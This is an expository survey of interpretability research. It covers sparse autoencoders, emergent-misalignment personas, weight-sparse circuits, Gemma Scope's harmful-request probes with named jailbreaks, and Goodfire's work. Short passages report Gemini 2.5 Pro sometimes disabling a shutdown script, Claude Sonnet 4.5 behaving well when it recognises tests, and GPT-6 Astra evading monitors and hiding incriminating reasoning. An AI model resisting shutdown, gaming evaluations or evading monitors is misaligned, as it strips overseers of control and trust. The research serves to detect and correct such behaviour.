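A real audit would also have to find problems nobody has a test for. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, not the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona latent came 58th, and three sarcasm latents also made the top 100. A person reading the top 100 would probably have noticed them, but the steering step still needed a test for the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues call theirs a relatively straightforward case because they already knew what was wrong, a model could easily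 grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief.

The OpenAI researchers said the experience had made them more positive about autoencoders, which had given them testable hypotheses faster than simpler methods had. But a simpler method also worked for Soligo and colleagues, who took the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers from another model. Adding this single vector could cause misalignment, and removing it could reduce misalignment. The autoencoder's main advantage here was that it split the change into parts people could recognise, such as a villain and several kinds of sarcasm.

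### Repairing the model with good examples

The most effective repair was to take the model fine-tuned on insecure code and train it on secure code, without using the autoencoder. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, or a single ambiguous answer. Training on a similar number of correct answers about health lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the faulty training data had been code.

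On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 training steps of repair. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and the activation of latent #10 had fallen, but not to its original level. Good advice in an unrelated area seems mainly to stop the fault from spreading, while leaving more of it in place than secure code does.

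### Similar latents in Llama and Qwen

A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme was pursuing the same idea in May 2025 and stopped after OpenAI published. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports results for two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The project trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the chat models, using a mixture of web text, conversations and a little misaligned material. It then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice and looked for latents that pointed in the same direction as the change in average activations.

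Some of the latents closely resembled OpenAI's. One in Llama responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to act evil, and another responded to "AntiGPT" prompts. Qwen had latents for sarcasm and fictional villains. Setting ten of these latents to zero in one layer of each model significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and the answers stayed coherent.

Two groups reached similar results with different models and training data, which is good evidence that personas play some part. But people chose the ten latents in each model with the help of labels and misalignment ratings from Claude, so the selection favoured latents that looked relevant. In Llama, the activation of the same latents also rose surprisingly far after training on good medical advice, though less than after training on bad advice. A monitor that reacted to any increase might therefore also flag harmless training.

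### From differences in activation to estimates of cause

OpenAI's model diffing could miss a latent that caused the misaligned behaviour if its activity had changed only a little. Steering directly tests whether a latent causes the behaviour, but it requires generating and grading many answers, so the team could test only the latents whose activity had changed most. The method also needs a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison.

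In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried a different way of choosing which latents to test. They gave one model the same prompt several times and collected pairs of answers, one bad and one acceptable. For each latent, they wanted to know how much less likely the bad answer would become if the activation along the latent's direction were at its average value. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents, so they estimated it from the slope of the loss:

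δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the latent's decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the activations. A single backward pass computes g, and the same g works for every latent.

The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it treats the loss as a straight line between the current activation and the average. Suppose the activation along one latent's direction is 10 units above average and the slope of the loss there is −0.01. The latent's attribution is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Another latent is only 2 units above average, but its slope is −0.5, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Ranking by activation would put the first latent on top, although the second made ten times as much difference to the answer.

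The researchers then subtracted the acceptable answer's attribution from that of the bad one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ:

δ_bad − δ_good = −((g_bad − g_good) · d)((a − ā) · d)

Directions that help both answers equally, for example by making the text grammatical, cancel out. The remaining directions are unusually active on the prompt and favour the bad answer over the good one.

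The straight-line assumption can fail when the loss has levelled off at the current activation. The slope there is close to zero, so the latent gets almost no credit, even if a larger change would alter the answer completely. The formula also leaves out the encoder, so it measures the model's activity along the latent's direction rather than the value the autoencoder would give the latent.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases they steered with the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation. The attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

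The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent in either list. GPT-5 described the text that activated the latent as long-form political argument, but the answers the latent produced as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Like some of the latents EleutherAI studied, this one seems easier to label by its effects, since a label based only on the political passages would not have suggested a link with either problem.

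Attribution removes the need for a second model, but it still requires examples of the bad behaviour. The steering tests also leave some doubt about cause. Using a latent to make a well-behaved model worse shows what the latent can do, but it may not have had that effect in the original answer. Tests that suppressed a latent in the misbehaving model give better evidence of its role there.

### The helpful assistant latents

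The original study had looked at latents whose activity rose after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The team used the same autoencoder and steered the misaligned models with each latent, this time to restore its activity.

Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour concern giving advice or answering questions. The latent whose activation fell most, #-1, responds to instructional and consumer advice on the web. In conversations, it is the most active latent on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, so the researchers called it the "assistant persona" latent.

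Strengthening this latent brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Steering with any of the other re-aligning latents made the models less coherent. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's work of steering that corrected a fault while keeping nearly all answers coherent, although the reported tests don't show whether the models lost other abilities.

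Weakening latents in this group usually did little to make the original GPT-4o malicious. GPT-5 described answers with the assistant latent weakened as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", and answers with it strengthened as clear, neutral and practical. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, could make a model more or less malicious. OpenAI concluded that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour while the assistant latents protect against it. The second-best latent for restoring good behaviour fits this account less neatly, because it represents sad news, which has no obvious connection with being a helpful assistant.

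### Training models with few connections

All of these studies leave the language model as it is and search its activations for meaningful directions. In November 2025, OpenAI published work on training a model to be easier to understand from the start. Anthropic had tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active, but had given up. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections instead. This makes it difficult for the model to spread one concept over many neurons, because each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

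The researchers trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also mildly restricted the activations, so that about a quarter were nonzero.

The OpenAI researchers then looked for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts as possible while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Removing a part meant fixing its activation at its average value over the training text.

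The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the model removed, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The quotation mark circuit has just 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections. An early layer computes two signals from the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model writes. This is a complete account of how the model chooses the closing mark, whereas none of OpenAI's autoencoder studies gave a complete account of any behaviour.

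### A prediction from a circuit

A more complicated circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and uses a high average to identify nested lists.

Anyone who understands this mechanism can predict when it will fail. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the model writes two closing brackets when the average across tokens is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists. Putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake.

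Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which is some evidence that sparse and dense models solve the task in the same way. This result supports the explanation more strongly than a plausible diagram would, because the researchers worked out the failure from the circuit.

The simplest circuit was also the easiest to separate from the rest of the model:

| Task | Parts examined | Connections between those parts and the rest of the model |
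|---|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 4 | 41 |
| Count nested brackets | 6 | 283 |
| Track whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |

For the bracket task, the parts that the researchers left out of their main explanation had another 1,217 connections. They thought this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. They chose the three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Even in these models, some nodes had several meanings across the wider training text.

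Fixing the removed parts at their average values is also an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the full model does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights rather than circuits, and cites a 2026 essay titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect to train a leading model this way.

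They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to match layer by layer, using small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's own activations. Unlike the latents of an ordinary autoencoder, these already belong to a working circuit that shows how the sparse model uses them.

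In one test, the researchers changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and made the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are only two tests on four-layer models, but they suggest a use for the method that would take less compute. Gao and colleagues proposed training bridged models only on important subjects such as deception or refusal, instead of trying to explain everything a large model does.

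OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the approach "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that large parts of even these small models remained unexplained. It also said that reading a model's written reasoning had so far been more immediately useful than mechanistic interpretability, but that this method might stop working.

### Monitoring OpenAI's models in 2026

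According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra use a classifier on their activations to catch requests related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The classifier can pause an answer midway and pass it to a separate reasoning model, which decides whether to allow it. The article does not describe the classifier as a sparse autoencoder, and a classifier trained with labels would not need one.

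The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention autoencoders either. It describes monitors that follow the model's actions and written reasoning, and reports that monitoring has become harder. GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating statements in its reasoning, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

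## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and its negative results

In a 2024 progress update, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on how they work. By 2025 the team had developed two new designs and released autoencoders for every layer of two open models. It then deprioritized autoencoder research, partly because a much simpler method had been better at detecting harmful requests.

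### Two repairs to the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty makes the active latents too small. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Smith and colleagues (2024) addressed this by splitting the encoder into two parts, one that determines which latents are active and one that estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer lowers the estimated strengths. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported in April 2024 that gated autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as standard ones with about half as many active latents, on models as large as Gemma 7B.

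Three months later the team dropped the L1 penalty altogether. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a rule called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU_θ(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the number the encoder computes for one latent, and θ is a positive threshold that training sets separately for each latent. To see why a threshold helps, suppose that u is 3 when a feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent:

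| Activation rule | Latent when the feature is present | Latent when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 0.5 |
| ReLU with the encoder's bias lowered by 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 1 | 3 | 0 |

The plain ReLU produces a false positive. Lowering the bias removes it but also reduces the correct value by 0.5, while JumpReLU removes it without changing the correct value.

The training loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

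loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The last term counts the nonzero latents and ignores their size, so it causes no shrinkage. A count normally provides no gradient, but the average loss over many tokens does change when a threshold moves, since a few of them cross it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out how fast:

slope of the average loss = (reconstruction error added by dropping a borderline activation − λ) × (density of u at θ)

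They estimated this slope from the tokens where u falls within a narrow window around θ. The threshold stops moving when dropping a borderline activation would increase the reconstruction error by as much as it reduces the penalty.

On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than the gated design at the same sparsity, and matched or slightly beat OpenAI's TopK. Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents, and their ratings showed no clear difference between the three designs.

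JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents active on over 10% of tokens, and these were often hard to interpret. The L0 penalty does little to prevent them because it depends only on average frequency. Ten latents each active on 2% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 20% and nine that never activate. The high-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but they appear constantly when a reader looks at which latents are active on a text. The team later recommended weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent is active.

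### Autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, August 2024) introduced a set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders covered every layer of the 2B and 9B models at three points: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. For the 27B model, they covered the residual stream at three layers. The main release contained more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Each dictionary had between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. The total was over 30 million, though many probably overlap.

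Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which EleutherAI's Sparsify would have discarded, because they wanted to train many autoencoders on them with different settings. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once.

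Lieberum and colleagues said they released Gemma Scope to help outside researchers who couldn't afford to train such a collection of sparse autoencoders. Most earlier work on modern models had covered the residual stream at a single layer, often in a proprietary model. With autoencoders for every layer, researchers could try to trace how latents combine into a computation. The team hoped this would eventually help fix hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents.

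The team also published a list of open problems, including whether autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model and whether they improve performance on real tasks compared with fair alternatives. It later tested the second question itself.

### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier.

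The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations using labelled examples. The team compared it with classifiers that could use only one latent or a few.

They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, because it learns directly from the labels. But it can use every dimension of the activations, so it might also learn accidental patterns that happen to separate the training examples. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do this and might therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts. The team built a test set that differed from the training data in several ways:

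| | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca | AdvBench, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, a role-play prompt, a "cocky genius" prompt and an adversarial suffix | Evil Confidant and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Edits that make a harmful prompt harmless | Count the words in it, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |
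| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The edits are important because they leave the alarming words in place, so a classifier that detects only dangerous vocabulary would wrongly flag a request to count the words in a bomb recipe.

Smith and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on both its training data and further examples of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

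The best single latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the classifier was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The autoencoders might have been at a disadvantage because Gemma Scope's training text contained no real conversations with the model. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

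The researchers then trained a linear probe on each autoencoder's full reconstruction, to find out whether the necessary information was there at all. They compared its score with that of a probe trained on the original activations:

| Autoencoder | Score lost on training data | Score lost on similar prompts | Score lost on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
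| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original autoencoder, the loss was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on new prompts of a familiar kind. The reconstruction keeps enough information to recognise harmful requests that resemble the training examples, but it omits some of the information needed to recognise them in a new setting. This is a serious weakness for a monitor, since people who want to misuse a model will keep inventing new jailbreaks.

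The autoencoders helped clean the data. One latent that separated the two training sources very well seemed to respond to question marks. This led the team to notice that only the harmless source contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the autoencoders contributed. But autoencoders may not have been necessary for this, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

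### Can one task condemn a method?

Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations for the result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. The dictionary might lack necessary directions or represent them poorly. Or it might represent the accidental patterns as cleanly as the meaningful ones, so that training a sparse classifier would not favor the right latents. The team suspected a mixture of these.

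Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even if an autoencoder split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, a classifier built from a few of them might still generalise no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the negative result counts against the idea that classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, but provides little evidence about autoencoders in particular. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones.

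This is a good objection to the results from small sets of latents, but a weaker one to the reconstruction result, where the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

A commenter on the Smith post objected that the researchers had started with a human concept, harmful intent, and looked for it inside the model. The model might use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An autoencoder that found this concept would be working correctly but would perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it was about to refuse, which would better test whether latents match the model's concepts. But the original test was fair for developers who want to block harmful requests, because they need to detect harm as people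 define it.

Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was only one reason for the team's change of mind. Other attempts to use autoencoders, including for removing knowledge from a model, had also failed, and more flaws in autoencoders were becoming known. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. Nanda would have accepted a score slightly below the linear probe's, but thought such a large gap meant the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

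The team gave fundamental autoencoder research a lower priority, at least for now. Smith and colleagues wrote that autoencoders were not useless and that some people should keep working on them, but that the field had probably invested too much in them. They wanted future work to focus more on why autoencoders fail on practical tasks and less on small improvements in sparsity and reconstruction. Their next subjects included model diffing, reasoning models and models deliberately trained to deceive.

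### Choosing the problem before the method

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned this experience into a general approach. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks as its main aim. It now starts with a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence safe, looks for a measurable task on current models that would show progress, and then chooses a method. Researchers first try changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. Some Anthropic researchers already worked in a similar way, but relied more on open-ended exploration and used measurable tasks mainly as a final check.

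The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the behaviour it appeared to reveal. Google DeepMind thought this unlikely but important to check.

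Some problems can be solved without looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

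The team judged much of its 2024 work harshly by this standard. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an imperfect one to be useful, or what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The team thought it had learned far more from trying to use autoencoders for specific tasks.

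### Objections to the pragmatic approach

One critic in the comments argued that researchers can rarely predict which discoveries will matter. The critic said that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its effects within ten years, and that asking for this may steer people away from important science. Google DeepMind accepted that undirected research might produce more breakthroughs and said that some of the field should pursue it. But it thought many researchers already preferred such work and often stayed too long with unproductive ideas. It advised people doing exploratory work to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a testable prediction, though they could continue exploring if they had good reason.

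A task may also stop reflecting the problem it stands for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach overall but argues that it gives researchers no way to notice when this has happened. Google DeepMind did warn that a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. It advised researchers to keep looking for ways the task could mislead and to test on different data. Those checks should catch the failures researchers can imagine, but they might miss unforeseen failures in future models.

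*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the broader complaint that once researchers have a number to improve, they put less effort into understanding the model. Google DeepMind replies that a task can itself measure understanding. In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, researchers had to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. Even this test was imperfect, because the researchers had access to training data that included suspicious documents. Marks later acknowledged that searching the text by meaning was a good alternative to using an autoencoder.

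### Looking for what nobody expected

The team still recommends autoencoders for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for and so can't collect the labelled examples that a linear probe needs.

While studying hallucinations, two researchers supervised by the team found latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about the person or thing in the text. By steering with these latents, they could make the model invent an answer when it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. The team valued this more as evidence that autoencoders can help people discover things than for what it revealed about hallucinations. Once researchers have identified such a concept, the team recommends collecting examples of it and switching to a method that uses labels.

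Tom McGrath had made a stronger case in response to the negative results, arguing that learning without labels is the only way to find something new. Nanda agreed that discovery remained promising, but pointed out that researchers had originally hoped for much more, a clear and ideally complete list of a model's concepts. Marks was content with vague, approximate tools and saw another use for them. If researchers can't collect examples that separate an unwanted concept from a legitimate one, they may still be able to find and remove the unwanted concept's latents. Marks and colleagues had done this to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so that task doesn't show that autoencoders are needed.

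### Why the team released Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, the same month as its essay on pragmatic interpretability, the team released a much larger collection for the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledged that this seemed to contradict the team's decision to give research into new autoencoders a lower priority, but the team still hoped that the existing kind would be useful to others. These positions are compatible because a tool can be worth using even if improving it is no longer the best use of researchers' time. The release removes the main obstacle for outsiders, which is the cost of training.

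McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also cited the quality of outside research using the first collection and growing interest in tracing computations across layers. The new collection covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the base and chat models. The five sizes have 188 layers in total. Counting both versions, with three points per layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, that makes about 4,500 sparse autoencoders, not including extra ones for selected layers. According to Endigest, an automated summary of Google DeepMind's blog post, training involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, and the collection has more than a trillion parameters.

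It also includes transcoders for every layer and two kinds of model that span several layers. Crosscoders learn one set of latents for the activations at four different depths, which helps when a feature is spread over more than one layer. Cross-layer transcoders, available only for the two smallest models, use latents that can contribute to the outputs of several feed-forward blocks. In a comparison on the 1B model, explaining a prediction took fewer latents with cross-layer transcoders than with single-layer ones.

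The training method reflects some of what the team had learned since 2024. The team fine-tuned the chat autoencoders on the models' own replies to users, which it had not done for the first collection. It also added a penalty on frequently active latents, which eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. Finally, it used Matryoshka training, in which smaller parts of the dictionary have to give a good reconstruction by themselves. This reduces absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate in some cases where it should because a more specific one activates instead.

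Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets visitors explore safety-related latents in the 27B chat model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is an early outside study that uses the new collection. McDougall and colleagues again published a list of open problems. They wrote that they were less excited about new autoencoder designs and more interested in explaining jailbreaks, unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals. They also asked other researchers to find practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple methods.

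## Goodfire's commercial autoencoders and its return to neurons

Goodfire built its first product on sparse autoencoders. By late 2026 its researchers were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early, and that people could interpret most of them without training an autoencoder.

### Ember and the Llama autoencoders

Goodfire's Ember was a programming interface to the latents of open language models. Customers could find latents for a pattern or behaviour the model had learned, and use their own software to turn those latents up or down while the model ran. In January 2025 the company released the autoencoders behind Ember, which it had trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

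According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B works on layer 19 and has an average of 91 active latents per token. The one for Llama 3.3 70B works on layer 50 and averages 121. In earlier work on Llama 3 8B, Goodfire had found that a large collection of real chatbot conversations made good training text. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope was trained without it.

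To test steering, Goodfire tried to make the models talk like a pirate, or sound melancholy or anxious, in reply to greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each answer from 0 to 10. The announcement included neither these scores nor reconstruction errors, so readers could not tell how well the latents worked, or whether prompting the model to talk like a pirate would have worked better. Goodfire named steering, classifiers that people can understand and stronger defences against jailbreaks as promising uses.

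Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, also promoted autoencoders. The summary of his interview with Sequoia Capital, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, advertises "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders".

In 2026 Goodfire became more interested in using interpretability to shape models during training. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a method that splits each training update into meaningful components and applies only some of them. The post also raises the standard objection that if training penalises the bad thoughts a tool detects, the model may learn to have them in a form the tool misses. It suggests that Goodfire's method is structurally different from such a penalty, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid the problem.

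By November 2026 Goodfire offered products for language models and the life sciences on its website, and OpenAI referred to the company's tools as "the Goodfire platform". It is unclear how much of Ember remains in that platform. Neuronpedia still listed the Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder in 2026.

### Rereading the cat and the car

The argument for neurons came from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the early studies of InceptionV1 that helped create the evidence against them. One of those studies, *Zoom In*, made famous a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread such examples.

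Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Olah and colleagues had rejected this kind of explanation in 2020 because the images that most activated the neuron included whiskers and shiny bonnets. A shared shape could explain how one neuron came to respond to both cats and cars, but it doesn't by itself explain those details.

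Another example in *Zoom In* was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next. They took this for superposition, with the network storing the car in a combination of dog neurons. This would require a later neuron that reads the combination and picks out the car. Cammarata now reports that no neuron does this, and calls the pattern ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other with the required structure. This weakens the original evidence considerably, although the toy models of Elhage and colleagues still show that training can produce superposition.

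### Repairing InceptionV1

Interpreting the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed hopeless because researchers could make sense of almost none of its neurons. One explanation is superposition, in which a network that has run out of neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Cammarata blames the architecture for overloading the later layers, and says weak interpretability tools made the result look worse than it was.

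Improving the design without enlarging the network should remove the mixtures if the old design caused them, but not if the network had too few neurons. Cammarata trained the model with later design changes that researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. Superposition predicts that these networks would instead contain the most arbitrary mixtures, since they have the least room. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw in larger dictionaries, but it happens in the network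 itself.

This is the best evidence in the essay because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. But the experiment used an image classifier. A language model has to represent far more things, including rare names and facts, and rare features are the ones the toy models packed together.

### What 90% means in a language model

For language models, Cammarata relies on direct inspection. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% combine two related jobs, and Goodfire does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

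A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model were never negative, but most recent language models use a different type, called SwiGLU, which computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds a·w to the residual stream. Here x is the block's input, g and u are two directions the neuron reads, and w is the one direction it writes. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate that is nearly shut when g · x is very negative. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, it is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same vector it would otherwise add. If g · x is −3 and u · x is 2, the activation is only about −0.3.

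Counting poles separately is reasonable, since later layers can respond differently to adding and subtracting. But it also makes the figure easier to reach, because a neuron that handled one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles. This arrangement, with two unrelated features stored as +1 and −1 in a single dimension, is the simplest form of superposition and the one in Shi and colleagues' two-feature calculation. A high share of clean poles therefore does not rule out that form.

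The figure is far higher than earlier ones. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the increase does not show how much each contributed.

Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. It also activates when the next word is "boat". An automated tool had counted such cases as unrelated jobs because it used only the text before the activation, not the word that followed. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and considered only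 strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

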